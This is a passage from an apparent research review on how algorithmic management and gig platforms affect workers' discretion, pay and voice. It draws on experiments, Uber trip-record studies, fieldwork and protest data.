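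Drivers may have better reasons to ignore advice. *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of a large ride-hailing platform, points out that software designed to improve the whole system can give advice that conflicts with the recipient's interests. For example, a driver might reasonably refuse to move to a quiet area, even if the move would shorten passengers' waits. Platforms also find it hard to make gig workers use such tools, according to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, which tested software that helps workers for the grocery delivery company Instacart find products in shops. A platform can control what drivers see in an offer, or what it pays them, much more easily than it can make them follow advice.

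### Giving workers more choice

An experiment with food delivery riders in Asia comes closest to testing the effects of the discretion that platforms have removed. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Kyung recruited members of a large riders' union who worked for an app with 60% of the local market, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Software chose orders for the first group, recommended a list of orders for the second to choose from, and gave the third no help. Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those with no choice, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported more autonomy than the other two groups.

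In this case the riders gained from having a choice, but customers waited longer. A platform that competes on delivery speed would therefore have a reason to remove that choice, as the competition claim predicts when extended to workers. But riders who earn more and feel more autonomous might stay longer, which could save the platform money on recruitment. Union members who volunteer for an experiment on algorithmic control may care more about autonomy than other riders do.

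An experiment at the American clothing retailer Gap suggests the opposite. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) covers 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. For nine months from November 2015, 19 of the stores used measures such as fixed start and end times and the same shifts each week for some staff. The measures also aimed to give employees more control over their schedules. Productivity rose 5.1%, because sales increased 3.3% and the stores used 1.8% less labour. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness.

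Gap introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the value of employees' control. Regular shifts are also in some ways the opposite of discretion, since Uber drivers have no shifts. But the changes did limit managers' freedom to rearrange employees' hours to suit the store, and the stores did better as a result.

### From one company's profits to competition between companies

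Each of these experiments took place inside a single organisation, and none measured market share. If removing discretion makes a company 5% more profitable, the company might cut prices and take customers from its rivals. But rivals might copy the change, or survive because customers prefer their products. Companies that employ their couriers and compete with gig platforms provide a more direct market test, although they differ from the platforms in many other ways.

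Most of the experiments were also short. The three at Zalando and on Taobao lasted between 13 and 17 days, and only those at the car parts retailer and Gap ran for more than half a year. Some costs of removing discretion take longer to appear. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise AI could gradually lose their skills and their knowledge of customers' problems. If that happened, a company might find it hard to return decisions to people. Short experiments can also miss later gains from automation, such as savings from redesigning a whole department around software.

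Companies also choose what to test. Zalando began with the overrides it expected to be worst because blocking them carried less commercial risk. Its first result would have been misleading without the second.

The software in these experiments is old by today's standards. Most of it forecast demand or allocated tasks by a formula, and even Taobao's AI agent dates from 2024. People added the most value when they knew something the software did not, such as which analyst wrote well or what a supplier had heard. More capable AI could learn some of this from emails and past work if it had access to them. The results cannot show how long people will keep their advantage, and they probably understate what a company could now gain by replacing people.

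### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

Platforms took away some kinds of discretion but gave drivers much more freedom over when to work. Economists value this freedom by estimating a driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay for which the driver would work in a given hour. Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour. She would work for $12 on Monday evening, but on Tuesday her child is ill and she would need $30. If she can choose her hours, she works only on Monday and comes out $8 ahead. If she had to work one hour on both evenings, she would be $2 worse off than if she hadn't worked at all, because she would gain $8 on Monday and lose $10 on Tuesday.

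*The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) uses Uber drivers' records to estimate how their reservation wages changed from hour to hour. It finds that drivers gained more than twice as much from flexible hours as they would from less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible schedules at the same pay. Keith Chen had been Uber's head of economic research, and another of the four authors, Emily Oehlsen, had also worked there.

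*Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021) compared Uber's terms with taxi leasing, in which drivers pay a fixed sum for the right to drive and keep their fares. The researchers, including Jonathan Hall, who was an economist at Uber, offered random samples of Uber drivers in Boston a similar deal. Drivers could pay in advance and then owe Uber no percentage of their fares. Many who would have earned more under the lease turned it down. The researchers concluded that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without first paying for a lease.

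These studies are strong evidence that many drivers value flexible hours, and Uber's involvement does not explain away the choices drivers made. But neither measures what drivers lose when a platform hides a destination, changes how it calculates pay or closes an account.

Platforms can also usually afford to give drivers discretion over their hours, because drivers bear the cost of waiting for work. The competition claim therefore works better as a prediction about particular decisions than about discretion in general. Companies have a reason to remove choices that cost them money and to offer choices that attract workers cheaply.

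A platform can make flexible hours less attractive without banning them. One large ride-hailing company in Asia used an algorithm that favoured drivers who worked longer hours, including consecutive hours around midday or late at night. Those drivers earned 8% more an hour. Economists who modelled the market estimated that ending this preference would raise fares by 7.79% and lead another 10% of drivers to choose flexible schedules. If they are right, competition for passengers gives the company a reason to keep penalising drivers who choose flexible hours.

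## Trip records and earnings over time

Trip records cover many more years than the field experiments and show what happened to the workers. Platforms hold nearly all of these records, so outside researchers have had to get them through drivers, payroll services and banks.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requested this data for drivers who volunteered, and Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per request. Fifteen drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

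The study compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain in 2023. Uber had previously calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and it bars drivers from asking them. Around the end of 2024, the app began to show drivers a weekly average of Uber's share, but it still gives no figure for individual trips.

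### One trip under both systems

Sharp, in *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, quotes a London driver who used to enter his miles and minutes in a spreadsheet and calculate his exact pay. Suppose, with invented rates, that Uber charges £1.25 a mile and 25p a minute. An 8-mile trip that takes 40 minutes costs the passenger £20, and the driver keeps £15. On a busy evening Uber multiplies the fare by 1.5, and the driver's pay rises in proportion. Dynamic pricing might produce the same result in the afternoon and a very different one in the evening:

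| System | Passenger pays | Driver receives | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 25%, quiet afternoon | £20 | £15 | £5 (25%) |
| Fixed 25%, busy evening | £30 | £22.50 | £7.50 (25%) |
| Dynamic, quiet afternoon | £20 | £15 | £5 (25%) |
| Dynamic, busy evening | £30 | £16 | £14 (47%) |

The driver sees the £16 offer before accepting it, and so knows more about the trip than London drivers did in 2016. But the driver can no longer work out beforehand what an 8-mile trip will pay or how much more evening work will pay. Having no rate from which to estimate the next offer also makes it harder to decide whether to decline the £16. Because the passenger's price is hidden, the driver cannot tell that Uber's share has nearly doubled.

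### Hourly pay and waiting time

Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, as the employment tribunal did in the London case. On this measure, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14% after inflation. The second counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, as Uber does. On this measure, average pay fell by 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Both averages are before fuel, insurance and other vehicle costs.

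The two results differ because drivers spent more of their logged-in time waiting after the change. Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per hour on jobs shows that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall, and lower pay for time on jobs accounts for the rest. The 3% fall in pay for time on jobs is small enough to depend on the measure of inflation. The study used the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index.

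Drivers in the study blamed an influx of new drivers for the longer waits. Uber has little reason to prevent this because it does not pay drivers for time spent waiting. Dynamic pricing may also have lengthened waits if higher fares led passengers to take fewer trips. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new system from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

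Only 114 drivers had records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The gap between them narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Neither hours worked nor years of experience explained the gap, but the drivers who earned more had accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered.

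These results may overstate the fall in pay across all drivers. The volunteers are a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and Uber answered their requests after dynamic pricing had begun, when drivers whose pay had fallen had the most reason to ask for their data. The figures came from Uber, so the volunteers could not exaggerate their losses, but drivers who were doing well may not have volunteered. The campaign also has a stake in the result. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the related organisation Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, and that the organisation claims affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

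### Uber's share of the fare

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the study's figures and that its average share over a week had "remained stable for several years". Binns and colleagues did find that Uber's mean take rate was still 25% under dynamic pricing, although the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of the fare on some trips and lost money on others.

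Uber took a higher percentage of the fare on more expensive trips, so its share of total fares can rise even when its average percentage per trip is stable. Suppose Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues also found that drivers earned less per minute on trips with higher fares.

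The amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose by an estimated 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. Dynamic pricing probably explains only part of this rise, because the earlier period began in January 2020, when Uber still charged 20% commission, and included the worst of the pandemic. The study also doesn't mention adjusting these two figures for inflation. Take rates are missing for the year before dynamic pricing because Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022.

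Uber also said its British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). This does not contradict the finding on hourly pay, because total pay can rise when more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

### Whether drivers can predict their pay

To test how predictable pay was, Binns and colleagues built statistical models that used more than 60 facts about each trip. They trained each model on one year's trips and tested it on another's. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers'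 old knowledge had lost its value.

This is weaker evidence than the study's results on pay. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay under the new system followed a pattern that drivers might eventually learn, though no driver has access to pooled data from hundreds of others. Models trained on 2017 and 2019 trips also both scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which should not have happened if dynamic pricing had eliminated the old patterns. Changes in Uber's records may therefore explain part of the collapse in 2023.

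### Trip records from the United States

Uber separated passengers' fares from drivers' pay earlier in the United States, where the system covered 14 major markets by May 2017. Morris (2017) reports in *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* that Uber had by then acknowledged that drivers might receive a smaller portion of some fares.

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects drivers' trip records through a payroll data service. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 Uber trips between January 2017 and November 2024. Uber's take rate averaged 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024 before starting to rise again. The average is too high because the researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money. Drivers still overestimated it, guessing on average that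 Uber took 55% of their own fares, so surveys of drivers' opinions are a poor substitute for records.

Other American figures show a steady rise instead. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed nine years of records, covering about 50,000 trips, from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. According to Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), he found that Uber's share had risen from no more than 20% about ten years earlier to more than 50% in some cities by 2026. Neither his three drivers nor the 45 from Colorado are a nationally representative sample. Both studies show that Uber's share has changed a great deal since it stopped being a fixed percentage, but their results differ on whether it rose or fell after 2022.

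Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) compared passengers' and drivers' receipts from test trips in Portland, Oregon, and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of fares. Uber objected in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that the test placed drivers within a few feet of passengers. This would make Uber's share look larger than usual, because part of a driver's pay depends on the distance to the pickup. The objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to a separate analysis of Oregon trip data by Princeton researchers, which Consumer Reports also published. They put Uber's share at 44% and Lyft's at 52%.

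Uber says its US take rate is around 20% after subtracting the cost of insuring trips. It also says insurance made up 14% of the average fare in Colorado and 31% in California in December 2025. If Uber kept 20% in each state on top of those costs, the totals would be 34% and 51%, close to many of its critics' figures, so much of the dispute is about what to count. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), from the American workers' rights group NELP, cites a pay statement that showed 17% of passengers' payments going to Uber, 45% to the driver, and 38% to what Uber described as taxes and operating expenses. Subtracting insurance makes sense when estimating Uber's profit, but it doesn't change the driver's 45%.

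The newest figures are better for drivers. Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' earnings, reported in *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) that average gross pay per trip had reached $15.78, up 7.6% in a year and above its 2021 peak for the first time. That peak was in 2021 dollars, so pay per trip was still lower after inflation. In early 2026, fuel also took its largest share of ride-hailing drivers' pay in four years, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Gas Report* (2026).

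### Falling earnings before dynamic pricing

Drivers' average earnings had already fallen sharply while Uber still used published rates in most places. *The Online Platform Economy in 2018* examined payments from 128 platforms into 2.3 million accounts at Chase, an American bank, between October 2012 and March 2018. Average monthly earnings on transport platforms, which included delivery, fell by 53% between 2014 and 2018 (JPMorgan Chase, 2018).

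But monthly earnings depend on how much people drive. In a follow-up covering 27 metropolitan areas, the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that at least 45% of the decline came from people driving less often within the month. The number of drivers also grew more than twentyfold in five years. Many of the new drivers may have wanted only a few hours of work, so the fall in the average is weak evidence of what happened to someone who drove full time throughout.

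New drivers can also reduce hourly earnings without any change in how a platform calculates pay. The Sun Journal described research by Jonathan Hall of Uber and John Horton of New York University on the effects of Uber's fare increases. Drivers earned more at first, but the higher rates attracted new drivers while passengers took fewer trips, so earnings soon returned to their earlier level. The longer waits in Britain after 2023 could have a similar cause.

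### Higher fares and market power

Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) found that American passengers paid nearly 10% more in 2025, while platforms' fees per trip rose by over 33% and drivers' gross pay per trip rose by 3.6%. If competition for passengers had forced Uber to pay drivers less, at least some of the savings should have gone into lower fares. Consumer Reports puts Uber and Lyft's combined share of the American market at roughly 95%, and Uber's annual profit from ride-hailing at nearly $7.9 billion in 2025, up from almost $2.1 billion in 2019. With profits like these, Uber could probably afford to pay drivers more without losing its business. This evidence fits market power better than the competition claim, and it matches Fisher's model, in which Uber does not pass on low driver pay as cheap fares.

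Some of the evidence is harder to explain by market power. Insurance accounts for part of the rise in fees, and Uber spent years losing money, so investors in effect subsidized the low fares and high driver pay of its early years. Lyft is much smaller than Uber, but the Princeton researchers found it took a larger share of fares in Oregon. It also charged 14% less than Uber, according to the Gridwise data in Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*. Costs that are similar for every trip, such as insurance, make up a larger percentage of a cheaper fare, so Lyft's higher take rate does not necessarily mean it has more power over drivers.

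### Pay as a measure of discretion

Pay is a poor measure of drivers' discretion because the two can move in opposite directions. A driver who accepts every offer might earn more while making fewer decisions. Hourly pay can also fall because more people have joined the app, even though each driver can still make all the same decisions as before. Upfront fares gave American drivers more information about each trip, regardless of their effect on pay.

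Losing a known rate is closer to losing discretion, since drivers need some idea of future pay to decide when to work and which offers to refuse. It also weakens their voice. Sharp argues that it undermines collective bargaining because unions no longer have a wage rate to negotiate over. Drivers who don't know what the passenger paid also have little basis for challenging Uber's share of the fare.

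Dynamic pricing could also reduce what drivers gain from choosing their own hours, because that gain depends on earning more than their reservation wage. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that Uber was working on offering different trips to different drivers, based on their preferences and behaviour. If Uber could predict each driver's reservation wage, it could pay little more than that, and drivers would still choose their hours but lose most of the financial benefit. In the British records, pay varied more between drivers after 2023, but the records do not show whether Uber had tailored its offers to individuals.

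## Interviews, fieldwork and worker surveys on discretion and voice

Trip records show what drivers earned, but not what they knew when they accepted a job or whether anyone listened when they complained. To find that out, researchers have interviewed workers, read their forums and attended their meetings. The studies below begin in late 2014, and each covers a different group of workers, often in a different trade.

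### Drivers and freelancers in 2014 and 2015

For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) gathered about 1,350 items, mostly posts and messages, from five online forums for Uber drivers between December 2014 and September 2015. They also interviewed seven drivers at length. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the fare or the destination. A driver in North Carolina complained that he might drive 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, of which the driver received at most $3.20 before paying for fuel. Drivers who cancelled such trips risked deactivation. But Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding destinations may also stop drivers from refusing passengers based on where the passengers are going.

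Drivers' freedom to choose their hours came with conditions too. Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income if they accepted 90% of requests, completed at least one trip an hour, stayed online at least 50 minutes of every hour and kept a high rating. Drivers who took the offer were in effect working a shift. Drivers who declined the offer or never received it kept their flexibility but earned the ordinary rates, which Uber could cut.

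Drivers dealt with Uber almost entirely by email and text message, so they used the forums to compare screenshots and share workarounds. Some ended trips early so that the passenger would pay less and perhaps give a higher rating. People often join such forums because something has gone wrong, so the posts are probably more negative than drivers' general opinions. This bias matters less for the main finding, because whether the app displays a destination does not depend on drivers' opinions.

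Online freelancers had much more control over how they did their jobs. For *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) interviewed 107 freelancers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between September 2014 and December 2015, and surveyed 679 in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Their jobs ranged from data entry to programming. They were controlled mostly through ratings. Earlier research on call centres had described software that measured workers' every task, whereas these freelancers could largely decide how and when to work as long as the client was satisfied.

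This autonomy did not protect them from overwork. Many people were competing for the same jobs, and Wood and colleagues found that the system could lead to low pay, irregular hours, lack of sleep and exhaustion. Their sample probably leans in the opposite direction from Rosenblat and Stark's, because they recruited through the platforms and mainly interviewed freelancers who had been active for at least six months. People who had tried the work and given up were mostly missing.

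Workers can use ratings as a guide only if they understand them. Hatim Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelancing platform that kept workers from understanding their ratings. Vertesi and Enriquez (2025), in *The Ghost of Middle Management*, use Rahman's phrase "invisible cage" to describe the situation of workers who have no voice and must adapt to opaque changes. A freelancer who knows that late work lowers her score can decide whether a deadline is worth missing. If she doesn't know what lowers it, she may avoid anything that seems risky, even though the platform hasn't forbidden it.

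### Why the work can feel free

Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied for several years why platform workers feel they have choices when their options are narrow. A driver decides many times a day whether to accept a trip, where to wait and when to stop, but the company decides what the app offers and on what terms. Vertesi and Enriquez borrow Cameron's term "the good-bad job" for work that feels both empowering and oppressive.

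In *Selling the self*, a review of existing research, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) ask why people keep returning to platform work despite low pay and unpredictable software. They suggest that platforms encourage workers to think of themselves as the product they are selling, to bring their whole personality to the job, and to treat the work as a game. Workers then feel independent when they do what the platform wants. But the skills they gain, such as knowing how to take advantage of Uber's higher prices at busy times, may be useful only on one platform. Workers who depend on the income also have to work when there are customers, even if they can officially choose their hours.

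This explanation is hard to test because almost any answer from a worker can be made to fit it. Complaints can be taken as evidence of control, and satisfaction as evidence that the control is working. Workers' behavior when they have a real choice is a better guide. The Uber studies of flexible hours and taxi leases found that many drivers place a high value on choosing when to work, so at least part of the freedom they describe is real.

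Vertesi and Enriquez explain the mixture differently. They argue that platforms removed middle managers but automated only part of the managers' work. Workers do the rest without pay, for example by making sense of incomplete instructions. To get the job done, they have to follow the rules and also depart from them, and the platform may penalise them for either. If this is right, some of the discretion researchers observe is extra work that nobody else in the company does.

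### Dependence that begins outside the app

Van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, argues that researchers who concentrate on algorithms miss other reasons platforms have power over people. Between February 2018 and February 2020, he spent eight months in each of New York, Berlin and Amsterdam and conducted 151 interviews with food delivery workers and domestic cleaners. The article tells the stories of two of these workers, under the names Pablo and Tish.

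Pablo, a Spaniard living in Berlin, joined Deliveroo as an employee with a limit of 22 hours a week. He had health insurance through his wife and some support from the state. He later went freelance because freelancers, who received €5 per delivery, sometimes earned more. He then had to buy his own health and accident insurance, and he lost the state support once his earnings passed a threshold. By 2019, the app showed him the destination before he accepted a delivery, which it had not done before. He had also gained the formal right to refuse deliveries, but he accepted nearly every offer because he needed the money and believed that Deliveroo sent fewer offers to riders who refused. Deliveroo denied using acceptance rates in this way.

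Tish cleaned homes in New York through the platform Handy. Her hourly rate rose from $15 to $22 as she completed more jobs. After a two-month break for illness she was back at $15, and Handy had made the top rate harder to reach. When a client didn't let her in, Handy charged her $50 for not turning up, and her appeal failed. She stayed partly because she had spent so long building her ratings. When Handy permanently closed her account, she also lost access to the record of almost 700 jobs she could have shown to new clients.

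Van Doorn's interviewees depended on platform income more than gig workers generally do, and he did not choose the two stories because they were typical. The stories still show how the same software can have much more power over one person than another. A student with family support can ignore a bad offer that a parent with rent to pay has to accept. Public health insurance that did not depend on employment status would have given Pablo more freedom to refuse work without any change to the app.

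This makes it harder to use platforms to test the disempowerment argument, because some of the power that researchers attribute to software comes from workers' lack of alternatives. It also suggests that drivers could lose influence before robotaxis replace them. If AI eliminated many other jobs, drivers would have fewer other jobs to turn to and more competition from people joining the apps.

### More flexibility and weaker organisation

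Giving workers more individual freedom can make it harder for them to act together. In *Disconnecting labour*, Mendonça and Kougiannou (2022) followed couriers for a food delivery company in one British city from February to December 2019. During that time, the company made two major software changes that gave couriers more flexibility. The researchers interviewed 29 couriers and two managers, observed nine meetings of a network couriers had set up to organise themselves, and read the network's minutes, online discussions and emails with the company.

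Mendonça and Kougiannou found that the changes made the workforce more divided and compliant. Couriers worked for different reasons and wanted different things from the company, which made it harder to agree on demands. For example, someone who lives on delivery income may want fewer couriers and better pay per order, while someone who delivers after another job may care most about logging in at any time. Competition among a surplus of couriers also weakened their ability to organise.

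Eighteen of the 29 couriers did not belong to the network, so the findings do not come only from committed organisers. But the study covers one company in one city, so it cannot show how well the network would have done if the software had stayed the same. The study does not need to show that managers meant to divide the couriers, since more flexible working could have divided them anyway.

The finding matters for the persistence claim because the couriers gained discretion while losing voice. The company gave them more control over their own work but kept the power to change the system again, and they were less able to resist if it did. Counting only how many decisions each courier could make would make the changes look like an improvement.

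### Losing an account

Deactivation takes away all of a worker's discretion on a platform at once. Van Doorn describes how Deliveroo closed Pablo's account after an altercation at a restaurant, and how appeals by Pablo and his fellow riders failed. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that nearly a third of respondents had been deactivated. Platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers, or roughly one respondent in seven, of wrongdoing.

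The first figure may be too high for Texas as a whole, since people who have lost an account have more reason to answer questions about it. Human Rights Watch also campaigns on the issue, and its *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) urges European governments to pass national laws protecting gig workers. The share of workers who were cleared is harder to dismiss, because it depends on the companies' own later decisions. It shows that workers can exercise a form of voice by successfully challenging a deactivation, but also that platforms often act before they have established what happened. Workers who were not cleared may include some who never appealed, so the figure does not show that the other deactivations were justified.

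### Protests around the world

Platform workers have protested often, according to the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, a database built by researchers at the University of Leeds. Some early writers on platforms had predicted that workers scattered across a city, with no shared workplace, would be unable to organise. Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024) analyse 1,271 protests in 57 countries between January 2017 and August 2020 in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective*. They searched news reports in more than 100 languages and added 160 protests from a separate record of strikes in China. Almost all the protests involved food delivery or ride-hailing.

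Strikes and "log-offs", in which workers switch off the app together, made up 38% of the protests, and demonstrations another 36%. Legal action accounted for 16%. Most protests lasted a day and involved fewer than 100 people. Informal groups of workers took part in about 80% of them, and unions in about a third.

The table shows how the causes and methods varied. A protest could have several causes, so the columns for causes overlap.

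| Region | Share of all protests | Over pay | Over employment status | Over deactivation | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30% | 62% | 30% | 7% | 21% |
| Asia | 27% | 75% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Latin America | 19% | 50% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| North America | 16% | 60% | 37% | 5% | 38% |
| Africa | 5% | 67% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 3% | 66% | 40% | 9% | 34% |
| **All regions** | | **63%** | **20%** | **6%** | **16%** |

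Pay was the most common cause of protests everywhere, whereas academic research has focused more on employment status and control by algorithms. Health and safety was a cause of 11% of protests before 2020 and 53% in 2020, when the pandemic began and Latin American couriers demanded protective equipment.

Workers may be concerned about deactivation even though few protests are about it. A pay cut reaches everyone on the same day, but deactivation affects people one at a time. Deactivated workers cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to work, because they have already lost access to the app. Some protests over pay may also be about control, because workers who object to an unpredictable rate are objecting to how the software sets it.

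The index probably misses many small protests that no newspaper covered, and it leaves out online freelancers, who have no shared physical place to protest. It also counts protests without adjusting for the number of workers, so the regional shares do not show where workers are most likely to protest.

Arets reports in *How and why does the platform worker protest?* that the index later grew to more than 2,000 protests. The index is a running total, so its growth does not show that protests had become more frequent. Arets also writes that unions are playing a growing role, but his figure for their involvement, 30%, is slightly below the share that Umney and colleagues found for 2017 to 2020.

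Simon Joyce, one of the Leeds researchers, told Arets that platforms had in one way made organising easier, because thousands of drivers and couriers who used to work for themselves or for small firms now have the same complaint about the same company. By concentrating control, platforms take decisions away from workers but also give them a common opponent, which a simple account of declining influence would not predict.

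### What protests have won

Nobody has a reliable count of how many protests succeeded. In *Launching the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest*, about the index's public launch in March 2023, Umney and Trappmann explain that most strikes by platform workers last less than 24 hours, which could mean that workers win quickly or that they give up. Success is also hard to define, because a company might withdraw a pay cut after a strike and then bring it back in another form.

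The index's closest measure of lasting gains is a category for protests that led to a formal outcome, such as a new union, a works council or a collective agreement. Only 4.6% of the protests, or about 58, fell into this category, which includes new worker organisations that may never have won anything from a company.

In Germany, employees have a legal say in some workplace decisions through elected works councils. For *We were an authority they couldn't bypass*, Neumann (2025) spent a year in 2022 and 2023 studying works councils at a food delivery company he calls BiteFleet. He conducted 37 interviews and analysed 39 agreements between the councils and the company. Couriers had first organised informally and then used their legal rights to set up councils, which helped more couriers to organise.

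The works councils gave couriers a real voice in their conditions, improving shift planning, health protection and sick pay. But the company excluded the councils from core decisions about the software that organises work, so couriers had very little say over the algorithms. This supports a narrow version of the persistence claim, in which companies make concessions on many conditions of work but keep control of the system that assigns it. However, the couriers were employees, and most platform workers cannot elect a works council.

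Similarly, according to OnLabor's *Governing Platform Work* (November 2026), new laws in Latin America recognise platform workers but offer few protections to help them challenge automated decisions or secure collective representation. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) describes a two-hour stoppage by hundreds of drivers and couriers in Mexico on 15 May 2026. They had already won recognition as employees, but they were still demanding fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with companies including Uber.

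Workers have also begun to organise across borders. *Asia's Gig Workers Unite Across Borders to Fight for Rights* (Le and Hendrix, 2026) presents recordings from a conference in Bangkok with delivery riders, online workers and trade unionists from India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. It was the second regional meeting of its kind. Such meetings build associational power, but they are far from giving workers a say in how platforms use software to manage them.

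### Whether workers have lost control over time

The fieldwork does not show a steady loss of discretion. Workers often have more say over a single job but less over the terms that apply to all their jobs. Drivers in 2015 accepted trips without knowing the destination, but Pablo could see it by 2019, and Uber now promises to show it to American drivers. Couriers in the British study gained flexibility. But judging by Rahman's freelancers and the British trip records after 2023, workers seem less able than before to predict what a job will pay or what will damage their standing.

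Tish's experience suggests that terms may also worsen as a platform grows. Handy paid her well at first and had no fines, then added fines and made its best rate harder to earn. Joyce describes a similar pattern for drivers, whom platforms attract by promising higher earnings before pushing rates down. The dependence claim predicts this if platforms need to recruit fewer people once established, although any employer with a growing surplus of applicants might do the same.

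Differences between studies from different years are weak evidence of a trend, because almost none of the studies return to the same people. Van Doorn struggled to arrange even second interviews. Research cited by Cameron and colleagues suggests that a typical ride-hailing driver stays on the platform for less than six months, so the drivers of 2015 and 2025 are mostly different people with different expectations. A driver who joined after Uber stopped publishing its rates may not miss them. The British trip records cover the same 114 drivers before and after the introduction of dynamic pricing, but do not show whether those drivers could challenge a decision.

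Worker voice has not developed as the persistence claim would suggest. In 2015, Uber drivers mainly had forums where they could complain to one another. Since then, platform workers have held strikes on every inhabited continent, founded unions and, in Germany, negotiated dozens of agreements. It is too early to tell whether most of these gains will last, and couriers could lose them without any change in the software. Deliveroo, for example, left Germany in August 2019, and works councils have no power over a company that has left the country.

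## How representative gig platforms are of other workplaces

Most of the evidence so far concerns drivers and couriers. How far it applies to other workers depends on whether ordinary employers use the same kinds of software, and whether that software has the same effects on people with employment contracts, managers and sometimes a union.

### How many people work through platforms

Estimates of the number of platform workers vary widely. In *Working Without Borders* (2023), the World Bank put the number of people doing gig work online at between 154 million and 435 million worldwide. That range covers remote work, such as data entry or design, but not driving or delivery. European officials often quote 43 million platform workers in the EU, but this was a forecast for 2025, made when the estimate was about 28 million.

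Much of the variation in estimates of the number of platform workers comes from how much platform work a person has to do before researchers count them. A student who delivered food on two weekends would be included in a count of everyone who earned anything through a platform in the past year, but not in a count of people whose main job is on a platform.

The number of people whose main job is platform work is usually more relevant to the disempowerment argument, because people who earn a little extra through an app can more easily ignore a bad offer. The forecast of 43 million equals about a fifth of the number of people employed in the EU, but far fewer people make a living from platform work.

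### Surveys of ordinary workplaces

Employers report the most algorithmic management. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It asked them whether their firms used any of 15 tools, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. The share of firms using at least one tool was 90% in the United States, 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more.

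These figures are weak evidence of how much software controls a typical employee. A firm counts as a user even if its only tool records when people start and finish work. The American results also come only from managers, who may see the tools differently from the people they manage.

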